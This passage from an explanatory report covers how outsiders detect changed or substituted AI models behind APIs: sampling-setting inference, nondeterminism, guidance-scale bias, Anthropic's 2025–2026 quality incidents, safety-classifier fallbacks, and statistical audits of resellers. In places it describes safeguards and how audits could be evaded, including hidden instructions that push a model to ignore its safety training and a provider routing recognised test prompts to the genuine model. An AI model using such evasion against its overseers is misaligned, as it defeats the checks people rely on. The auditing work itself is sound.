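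They also tested ChatGPT in December 2022 and January 2023. When they asked it 115 times to roll a twenty-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. Chance is a poor explanation, since a fair die would miss any given number in 115 rolls only about 0.3% of the time. With versions of GPT-3 as the reference, their top-p estimates from four prompts were 0.74, 0.79, 0.84 and 0.86, averaging 0.81.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check that figure. The four estimates should agree if ChatGPT used a single top-p value and GPT-3 was a good reference, but they are rather far apart for a method that aimed to be within 0.05. The model may also have assigned low probabilities to some of the numbers on the die. Ippolito and colleagues point out that a router could produce the same pattern. If a platform spread requests over several servers with different models, and each always gave its most likely answer,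 the combined outputs would look like top-k sampling.

Naseh and colleagues recovered the temperature as well, but they assumed that the investigator knew the model's own probabilities for at least the two most likely tokens. If p₁ and p₂ are those probabilities, and q₁ and q₂ are the frequencies in the outputs, then

T = ln(p₁ / p₂) / ln(q₁ / q₂)

For the tea drinker's chatbot, ln(60/40) / ln(69/31) gives about 0.5, the correct value. The formula still works if the platform also applies top-k or top-p, as long as neither token is removed, because the rescaling multiplies q₁ and q₂ by the same factor. Once the temperature is known, a similar comparison gives the top-p value.

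The method's weak point is that the investigator must already know the model's own probabilities. An investigator who wrongly believes that the model's own preference is 55/45 would infer a temperature of 0.25 from the same outputs. Naseh and colleagues suggest taking the probabilities from the API where it provides them, approximating them with a public base model, or first copying the model with a separate attack. Their method was cheap, at $0.80 to $40 for the four versions of GPT-3, but they tested it on systems they had set up themselves and not on a commercial product with unknown settings.

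Both studies predate commercial reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the answer, and their methods do not carry over directly. The methods rely on the first token of the answer being one draw from a distribution that the prompt fixes. A reasoning model asked to roll a die might first write "let's say 14", after which the answer 14 is almost certain at any temperature. The settings would then mostly affect the hidden reasoning, and their effect on the answers would be mixed with the effect of what the model had already written there. An investigator who could read the complete reasoning, or switch it off, might be able to adapt the methods.

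Mild truncation would be hard to detect even without reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic gave 0.99 or 0.999 as the typical top-p threshold for Claude. Either threshold leaves a 60/40 preference unchanged, and an estimate with a margin of 0.05 could not distinguish that threshold from no truncation.

### Different answers at temperature 0

The same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. A researcher could easily mistake the difference for the effect of a new checkpoint or an edited system prompt.

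Part of the reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1000. If the computer adds the two fours first, 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A language model performs a huge number of such additions for each token.

According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, the same prompt can produce different outputs because the order in which the server adds numbers depends on the batch size, meaning how many requests it processes together. Thinking Machines rejected the common explanation that the outputs vary because the cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. For a given batch size, the order of addition is fixed. The software may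 split one long sum across several cores to keep them busy when the batch is small, but give each core a whole sum when the batch is large. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which no user can see or control.

Thinking Machines tested this with an open model, Qwen3-235B. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

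When the researchers replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since the weights, prompt and temperature stayed the same. The fix is slower, which gives providers a reason not to adopt it. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed-order versions.

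Rounding can change the choice of token only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, but one different token changes the input for every token after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics processors can change answers, as batch size can, and that the problem is worst in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

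A single changed answer at temperature 0 is therefore weak evidence that the provider changed anything. Identical answers are also not reliable evidence that the temperature is 0. Ippolito and colleagues note that a service using random sampling might still repeat answers because it reuses random seeds or returns stored answers.

### Guidance scale in image models

Most image generators discussed so far are, or may be, diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The setting that most resembles temperature is the *guidance scale*, which controls how strongly the prompt influences each step.

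In the usual method, the model predicts the noise twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. Call the predictions e(prompt) and e(empty). The platform then combines them using the guidance scale w:

guided prediction = e(empty) + w × [e(prompt) − e(empty)]

At w = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. At higher values, the platform exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. This makes pictures match the prompt better but vary less, and it also exaggerates any association between an occupation and a gender.

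Because the empty prompt has tendencies of its own, guidance can reverse the direction of a bias. Suppose a model draws women in 63% of pictures for the empty prompt and in 55% for "a lawyer" at w = 1. The word "lawyer" has shifted the pictures towards men, even though most still show women. In an idealised calculation where only gender matters, each unit increase in w multiplies the odds of a woman by the same factor, and at w = 4 only about 31% of the pictures show women. An auditor testing at w = 4 would find a bias towards men in a model that slightly favours women without guidance.

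*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides total bias into two parts. *Model bias* is the difference between the target and the result at a reference scale, and *guidance bias* is the further change when the scale moves away from the reference. With a target of 50% and a reference of w = 1, the model bias for the imaginary lawyer is +5 points and the guidance bias is −24, for a total of −19. The division depends on the reference. If it were w = 4, the whole −19 would count as model bias, so attributing bias to the model requires stating the conditions, as it does with system prompts.

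Kim and colleagues used real models to generate faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. On FLUX.2, an open image model, the share of women differed by 15.9 percentage points on average between the scales that gave the highest and lowest shares. In another test, with 25 occupations, raising the scale exaggerated the real-world majority for 96.2% of the prompts about mostly male occupations, but for only 39.6% of those about mostly female ones. Kim and colleagues traced part of this asymmetry to the empty prompt. Changing the scale tended to leave the gender balance unchanged where about 63% of the pictures showed women, which suggests that the empty prompt leaned towards women. When they shifted the empty prompt towards men, this figure moved to 50% and the asymmetry shrank.

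The researchers also tested models that others had retrained or edited to be fairer. The outputs of these models became less balanced when the guidance scale moved away from the value used for the correction. For one model, the share of women still varied by 19.3 points across the scales. The researchers' own method, StayFair, reduced this to 9.4 points by adjusting the empty prompt for each occupation.

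Checking every scale requires generating many pictures. In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a small network to predict how masculine the people in a picture would look at a given scale, without generating the picture. This was about 19 times faster per sample. They used it to audit Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without StayFair, on three prompts. An automatic classifier rated each picture from 0 to 1, and the model failed if its average at the worst scale was clearly more than 0.10 away from 0.5.

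| Prompt | Worst gap, standard | Worst gap, with StayFair | Verdict on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.26 | Failed |
| Librarian | 0.41 to 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.44 | Failed |
| Scientist | 0.07 to 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.14 | Inconclusive |

The standard model drew masculine lawyers and feminine librarians at every scale tested, so no scale in that range would have hidden either tendency. The interval understates the uncertainty in the scientist result because it covers only the chance variation in the small network's predictions. For this prompt, those predictions differed from the real scores by 0.04 to 0.09 on the researchers' distance measure, nearly as much as the tolerance of 0.10.

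Both teams could set the scale themselves because they ran open models. If a closed product uses guidance and does not let users adjust it, outsiders see results at only one, unknown value. A comparison of two such products at their default settings, like the one by Raza and colleagues, may partly reflect a difference in their guidance scales.

### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Sampling settings are deliberate, but a platform can also run the model incorrectly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the best-documented case. Users began to complain about Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and eventually found three overlapping faults in its servers.

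| Fault | Active | Claude models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August, fix deployed 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted token probabilities | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not given |
| Compiler bug in token selection | From 25 or 26 August, removed 4 to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not given |

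The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to these servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked on 31 August. Anthropic does not explain why these servers gave worse answers.

A configuration mistake on some of Anthropic's servers corrupted the probabilities. Tokens that should have been very rare occasionally became likely, so an answer in English might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. This was a platform fault, even though it occurred before sampling, because the weights were intact and the servers were computing the wrong distribution from them. A user could reasonably have blamed the training data instead.

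The compiler bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. Different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could produce different results for which token was the most likely. Anthropic added a workaround. In August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. This bug was in the approximate method the software used to find the most likely tokens quickly, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes.

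Dropping the top token can reverse a preference. The chatbot that prefers tea to coffee by 60/40 would answer "coffee" whenever the bug removed "tea" from the list, at any temperature. The bug also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

### Why users disagreed and the tests missed it

Some users had serious problems while others noticed nothing, partly because routing was "sticky". After one request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too, which concentrated the bad answers in certain conversations. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during this period had at least one misrouted message. This is far higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because someone who sends many requests has many chances to hit a rare fault. If 1% of requests were misrouted independently,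 a person who sent 36 would have about a 30% chance of being affected at least once.

The symptoms also varied by model and by the company that served it. Amazon and Google offer Claude through their own clouds, and neither service had the corrupted tokens or the compiler bug. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two people using Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day could therefore have given different but accurate reports of its quality.

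Anthropic ran benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but it admits that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a bad token might not change the final score. The scores were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine load-balancing change.

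Anthropic's account developed over several days. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a status notice that attributed the problems with Sonnet 4 to bugs affecting "a small percentage" of requests. That description was fair for 0.8% of requests but less so for 16%. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company discovered only on 12 September that Opus 3 was also affected. It could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and removed the code there as a precaution. So even with the weights, the code and the server records, Anthropic could not establish whether that bug had affected one of its main models.

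Some users suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving money by serving a worse model at busy times. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot verify this, and deliberate cost-cutting could have produced much the same complaints as a routing error. But Anthropic's detailed account of the faults makes the denial more credible, because it explains the uneven pattern of complaints and includes several embarrassing admissions.

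### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse, particularly in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identified three causes, but these were changes to Anthropic's products, and the company states that the API was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. The company added notices telling users they could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

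On 26 March, a change to Claude Code meant to save time and money introduced a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude therefore had no record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd decisions. The bug also prevented the platform from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

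The remaining cause was a line that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in its final response. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Anthropic later removed lines one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

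By this account, new weights did not cause either set of complaints. Both times, several changes with different schedules produced what looked like one general decline, and Anthropic's tests missed them. In 2026, this was partly because many employees used different versions of Claude Code from the public. InfoQ (2026) adds that the evaluations were too narrow to catch the 3% drop.

Outsiders had better evidence in 2026, because Claude Code keeps files of its sessions. InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. This was good evidence of a change, and it closely matched the symptoms that Anthropic later explained. She could not have identified the cause from the files alone, because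 a lower effort setting, deleted reasoning or a different checkpoint could each make a model edit sooner.

Running the same tasks directly through the API, with effort set to high, could have distinguished the first two explanations from a general change in the model. If Anthropic is right, performance would have declined in Claude Code but not through the API. The same test would have misled an investigator in August 2025, when the API had the faults too. Comparing Anthropic's API with Google's service would have been more informative then, because the faults barely affected Google's customers.

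## Model routing and silent updates

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered several models and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model answered the harder ones. The router based its choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions answered instead once a user reached a usage limit.

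The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had not worked for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had seemed much less intelligent as a result. If so, many people who thought they were trying the new reasoning model were presumably judging the fast one. OpenAI also said that it kept training the router on signals such as users' manual switches between models. ChatGPT's answers could therefore change over time even if the underlying models stayed the same.

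### One name, several models

A platform can also choose a model for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the question. It can send a request to a weaker model after a safety classifier flags it, or to a smaller one when the servers are busy. It can try a new checkpoint on some accounts before the rest. It can also point an undated product name at a new checkpoint without announcing it. These choices tend to leave different patterns:

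| What determines the model | Likely pattern in the answers |
|---|---|
| Router | Quality and style vary with the topic, difficulty and wording of the prompt |
| Safety fallback | Answers change on certain sensitive subjects |
| Server load | Answers change at busy hours, for many accounts at once |
| Experiment on some users | Two accounts get consistently different answers to the same prompt |
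| Undated update | All accounts change at about the same date and stay changed |

An investigator can look for these patterns by repeating the same prompts from several accounts, at different hours, for several weeks. The patterns are only clues, because other stages can produce similar ones. An edited system prompt, for example, also changes every account's answers from one day to the next. Faults can produce their own patterns, as when requests that Anthropic misrouted in 2025 clustered in particular conversations.

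### Fallback after a safety flag

Some providers now tell users when they switch models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that automatic switching is on by default for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. When a classifier blocks a request, the platform reruns it on a less capable model in the same conversation and displays a notice. The exception is attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which the platform blocks outright.

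Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have different classifiers. Opus 5.5 can fall back to a weaker model on questions about developing frontier language models, while Opus 5 does not. A user who compares the two on this subject may therefore be comparing Opus 5 with the weaker model, and could mistake the difference for a decline between versions if they missed the notice about the fallback.

How a model switch is disclosed also depends on the channel. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators dealt with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Through the API, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the evaluator had enabled fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

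Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index with Opus 4.8 as the fallback model, so the score is for a combination of two models. The company's labels also mention fallbacks. Its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* marks the Fable 5.1 entries "Default Fallback" but not the Opus 5 ones, and the company lists Opus 5.5 "with fallback" too.

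According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, Anthropic reported that fallback affected fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis measured it in about 8% of the tasks in its index. Both figures could be right, because the fallbacks in the index came mainly from science questions, which are probably much more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use.

Even when a platform fully discloses a fallback, evaluators cannot see how the original model would have answered the diverted questions. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the platform diverts 80 of them to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 gets 600 of the other 920 right. Fable 5's own score could be anywhere from 60%, if it would have failed all 80, to 68%, if it would have got them all right. Counting the diverted questions as failures gives the lower figure. As with the limited rewriter, repeating the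 test would not narrow the range. Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model without the added safeguards, but Anthropic had not released it publicly, so outsiders could not test it on the diverted questions.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Users suspected silent changes before these routers existed. By the summer of 2023, many were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered through its API. OpenAI had given the versions separate dates, so the researchers knew something had changed and wanted to find out how it affected the answers.

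The best-known test in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* asked the model whether numbers such as 17077 were prime and told it to think step by step. The first version of the paper used 500 numbers, all prime, and GPT-4 did far worse on them in June than in March. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that some headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

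In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a test containing only primes cannot distinguish a lost ability from a changed guess. If two models know nothing about prime numbers, and one always answers "prime" while the other always answers "composite" (not prime), the first scores 100% on 500 primes and the second scores 0%. Both score 50% on an equal mixture of primes and composites.

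Narayanan and Kapoor then tested the models on 500 composites and concluded that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The March version wrote out steps but often didn't carry them out. For 19997, it listed all the primes it needed to check and then said, without dividing by any of them, that none was a factor.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy on the combined set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June result supports the reply, because that version answered "composite" for 98.7% of the numbers and recognised only 12 of the 500 primes. (The paper gives 99.7%, but the two figures it adds are 49.9% and 48.8%.)

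The March result fits the reply less well. A model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%. To reach 84%, the March version must have recognised at least 340 of the 500 composites. The two teams chose different kinds of composites, which probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, or about 95% of the composites in that range. The March version could apparently recognise many easy composites but guessed "prime" for the hard ones.

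The June version might still have had this modest ability without using it. Its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March, because it did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a much smaller gap than with it.

A second task supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked how many "happy numbers" there were in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. But the instruction to think step by step had added 56.6 points in March and only 3.2 in June, so without it accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. Nearly the whole decline came from the new version's failure to write out its steps.

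A tester could have checked whether the ability was still there by using prompts that made the steps harder to skip, such as asking for the remainder after each division. If the June version had then matched the March version, OpenAI would have changed a default, not removed an ability. If it had still failed under many such prompts, a lost ability would have become more likely.

The scoring of computer code had a similar problem. The June version of GPT-4 added text around its programs, and the researchers counted only answers that would run without editing. AI as Normal Technology points out that this penalised the newer model without establishing whether its code was worse. Still, the change would have been a problem for developers whose programs ran GPT-4's answers directly, because a changed default can break such software just as thoroughly as a lost ability can.

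Zaharia confirmed that the researchers were not accusing OpenAI of degrading GPT-4 on purpose. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. The study provides good evidence that the API's behaviour changed, but no evidence of a general decline.

### How many answers a comparison needs

GPT-4's accuracy on the prime numbers fell by 33 points, and such a large change is easy to detect. Smaller ones can take a surprising number of answers. Suppose an investigator compares two *endpoints*, the addresses to which programs send their requests. The investigator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing differs (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each endpoint is approximately

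n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The formula assumes that the answers are independent.

| True rates | Answers needed from each endpoint |
|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | about 79 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 80% and 79% | about 25,600 |

The last row could result from partial routing. Suppose a product's usual model answers 80% of questions correctly, but the platform sends 5% of requests to a model that gets 60% right. The product's overall score is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 79%. If the platform always used the worse model, 79 answers from each endpoint would be enough to detect the difference. With 5% of requests routed to it, the investigator needs more than 300 times as many.

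Sticky routing makes the search easier. Suppose 5% of conversations go entirely to the worse model, and the investigator asks 100 questions in each of 40 new conversations. The better model would get 65 or fewer right in about one conversation in 3,000, while the worse model would do so in about 87% of its conversations. The chance that at least one of the 40 conversations scores that low is about 83%, and the risk of a false alarm is below 2%. The test takes 4,000 answers and assumes that the investigator already knows the better model's usual score and that earlier questions do not affect later answers.

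### Comparing whole distributions

An accuracy test reduces each answer to right or wrong. A 50-token answer contains much more information about the system that produced it, and a test that uses this information often needs fewer answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a method for any two endpoints that accept the same prompts. The tester collects a sample of answers from each and measures how similar the answers are, both within each sample and between the two. If P and Q are the two distributions and k measures the similarity of two answers, the statistic estimates

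D = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q)

Statisticians call this the *maximum mean discrepancy*. Suppose one chatbot recommends tea 60% of the time and coffee 40%, while another splits 80/20. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they do not. Two answers from the first chatbot match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), two from the second match 68% of the time, and an answer from each chatbot matches the other 56% of the time. D is therefore 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If both chatbots split 60/40, D would be 0.

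Longer answers rarely match exactly, so the researchers let k count the positions at which two answers have the same token. To see how large the statistic gets by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the statistic each time. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

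Gao and colleagues first tried the method on open models that they had altered themselves. Some versions were *quantised*, meaning that they stored their weights with fewer digits to save memory, and others had a hidden statistical watermark in their text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It had much less power when the two versions differed only by a slight reduction in precision.

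"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024. The researchers compared each endpoint's outputs with those of the published weights, which they ran themselves at two levels of precision, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost a dollar or less.

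Every endpoint from the search company Perplexity failed the test. When the researchers asked for continuations of a passage about a book on horror films, all three of Perplexity's gave the same publisher and year, while the reference answers varied. The researchers had requested a temperature of 1, but Perplexity might have used a lower temperature or different weights, either of which could have made its answers more uniform. For one Llama model, the gap between Perplexity's answers and the reference answers was about as large as the gap between that model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the size of the gap does not show which explanation is correct.

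Passing the test is not proof that a provider serves the original model either. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, yet all of its endpoints passed. It may not have quantised those particular models, or the test may have missed the difference. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

### Three later tests

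*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API with a copy of the model that the tester runs locally. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the tester collects one answer from the API and 100 from the local copy. The local copy then scores all 101 answers by how highly it ranked each of their tokens.

If the API uses the same model and settings as the local copy, its answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores. It might rank above 12 of them on one prompt and 85 on the next. Over many prompts, these ranks should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Too many at one end, or in the middle, would mean that the two systems differ. The method needs only one API request per prompt, but it can't be used on closed models because the tester needs the model's weights.

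*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) instead compares an endpoint with its own past. At temperature 0, most prompts produce the same first token every time, and a small change in the weights usually doesn't alter it. The method therefore uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied, so that rounding differences on the server can change which one the endpoint returns. Even a tiny change to the weights may break the tie, and the endpoint then returns only one of those tokens.

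A tester can find border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The researchers found at least one on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. They recommend using five border inputs, with 50 answers to each as a reference and three to each at every later check. If each prompt has two equally likely answers, an unchanged endpoint gives the same answer all three times with probability 1/4 for one prompt and (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, for all five. That result would look like a change, and an hourly check would produce such a false alarm about nine times a year, so it is sensible to wait and see whether an apparent change lasts.

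The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog explains one of them. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many weights. A customer who did not read the changelog could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed. Two other changes might also have been model replacements, but the researchers could not confirm the cause.

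*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test relies on models favouring some options even when asked to choose at random. The tester sends five simple prompts, such as a request to pick a number, letter or colour, 50 times each. A chi-squared test then compares how often each option appears with how often it appeared in 1,000 earlier answers from a trusted endpoint. The method combines the five results, giving most weight to the prompts with the largest differences.

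A tester can use this method for closed models, because the developer's official API can supply the trusted answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) also used official API answers as the reference, with Gao and colleagues' test, and found that one unofficial reseller's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 gave detectably different answers.

| Test | What the tester needs | Requests per check | Reported cost | Reported performance |
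|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reference answers, either from the original weights or from the same API earlier | About 250 | Under $1 | Median power of 77.4% against quantised or watermarked versions |
| Zhu and colleagues | The model's weights and a computer that can run them | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | Not given | Average power of 39% to 64% against versions with 4-bit weights |
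| Chauvin and colleagues | Temperature near 0 and earlier answers from the same endpoint | 15 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | Ranked a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time |
| Miao and colleagues | A trusted endpoint for the same model | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four claimed models |

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the tests, because the researchers tried them on different problems. Miao and colleagues' test mostly had to detect a completely different model, which is much easier than detecting the same model with less precise weights. The percentages for Zhu and colleagues are averages over shares of substituted requests from none to all. In the same comparison, Gao and colleagues' method averaged 21% to 63%. Against 8-bit versions of two models, neither method did much better than the 5% to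 10% one might expect from false alarms.

### What a rejection leaves open

When a statistical test rejects, it shows that something differs, but not which stage is responsible. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on hidden instructions that encouraged the model to ignore its safety training. It detected them with an average power of 86% to 90%, although the weights had not changed.

A missing space can be enough to get a model flagged. Gao and colleagues' method flagged one provider's version of a Mistral model in every trial. Zhu and colleagues found that the provider was removing the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When they put the space back, the method flagged the model in 21% of trials.

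Miao and colleagues changed the system prompt or settings but kept the same model. After large changes, such as a new persona or a long irrelevant text, the test rejected GPT-6 Sol every time. After minor changes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the checks, but some other models often failed. A customer who took every rejection as proof of a fake model would therefore accuse some honest relays.

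Miao and colleagues also offer a way to identify the substitute and estimate how often the relay uses it. In simulations where half the requests went to another model, the typical error in the estimated share was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. The calculation assumes that the difference comes from one of the candidate models. If a relay had only added a system prompt, the calculation could still identify a model the relay never used and give a precise-looking share.

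Border inputs are so sensitive that they can also mislead. If a provider adopted fixed-order calculations like those of Thinking Machines, each border input would presumably always produce the same answer. The test would then detect a change even though the weights and prompt had stayed the same.

Closed models are also hard to check because there is little to compare them with. Investigators can compare a reseller's endpoint with the official API, but nobody outside the company has an independent copy of the model for checking the official API itself. Usually the only reference is the same endpoint's earlier answers. These can reveal an update, but they can't show that the endpoint served the advertised model to begin with. If a provider had used a quantised version from the first day, the answers would show no change. An investigator who starts collecting answers only after complaints begin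 has no earlier ones to compare.

The tests are also weaker when a provider uses the substitute for only some requests. If the 60/40 tea drinker's chatbot sends 5% of requests to the 80/20 one, its overall rate for tea rises from 60% to 61%, and D falls from 0.08 to 0.0002. D is 400 times smaller because it depends on the square of the difference between the rates, which is 20 times smaller. In a check with 250 requests, the substitute would answer only about 12.

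This calculation assumes that the provider chooses at random which requests go to the genuine model. A dishonest provider could try to recognise test prompts and send them all there. Recognising them would be fairly easy if they were hundreds of requests to pick a colour, or a single meaningless token sent three times every hour. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts to avoid detection, but they have not tried their method against a provider that knows how it works.

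## Filters and safeguards outside the model

When a chatbot declines to answer, the model may have generated the refusal, or the platform may have blocked the question before it reached the model. The user may see the same message either way.

A *learned refusal* comes from the weights. The developer's training rewarded refusals on certain subjects, so the model gives a high probability to words like "I can't help with that" when those subjects come up. A refusal can also come from a separate program. An *input classifier* checks the prompt and determines whether it reaches the model. An *output filter* checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still producing it. The crudest of these programs block any text containing words or names on a fixed list, whatever the text is about.

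Only a learned refusal follows the weights into other products.

### Signs of an imposed refusal

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested five Chinese chat services in March 2025. They asked each service 80 potentially sensitive questions in English and in two written forms of Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the data the servers sent to the researchers' browser to compare it with what appeared on screen.

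When researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen who the leader of China is, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user was left with only a warning about inappropriate content. A language model cannot take back tokens it has already sent, so an answer that appears and then vanishes is strong evidence that a separate program removed it. A display fault could also remove text. The researchers considered this explanation for Baidu's service, which cut off most of some answers, and rejected it because the same questions lost their answers in repeated runs. A platform can also hold an answer back until a filter has checked it, so an answer that stays on screen is only weak evidence that there is no filter.

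The response data may also contain a *stop reason*, a label for why the answer ended. DeepSeek usually returned "stop", but returned "content_filter" for blocked answers. Qwen's error messages also showed whether the block occurred at the input or output stage. Such labels are usually the most direct evidence an outsider can get of whether the model or the platform caused a refusal, but they are the provider's own report, and not every provider supplies them. ByteDance's Doubao sent no explicit error code and displayed its refusals like ordinary answers.

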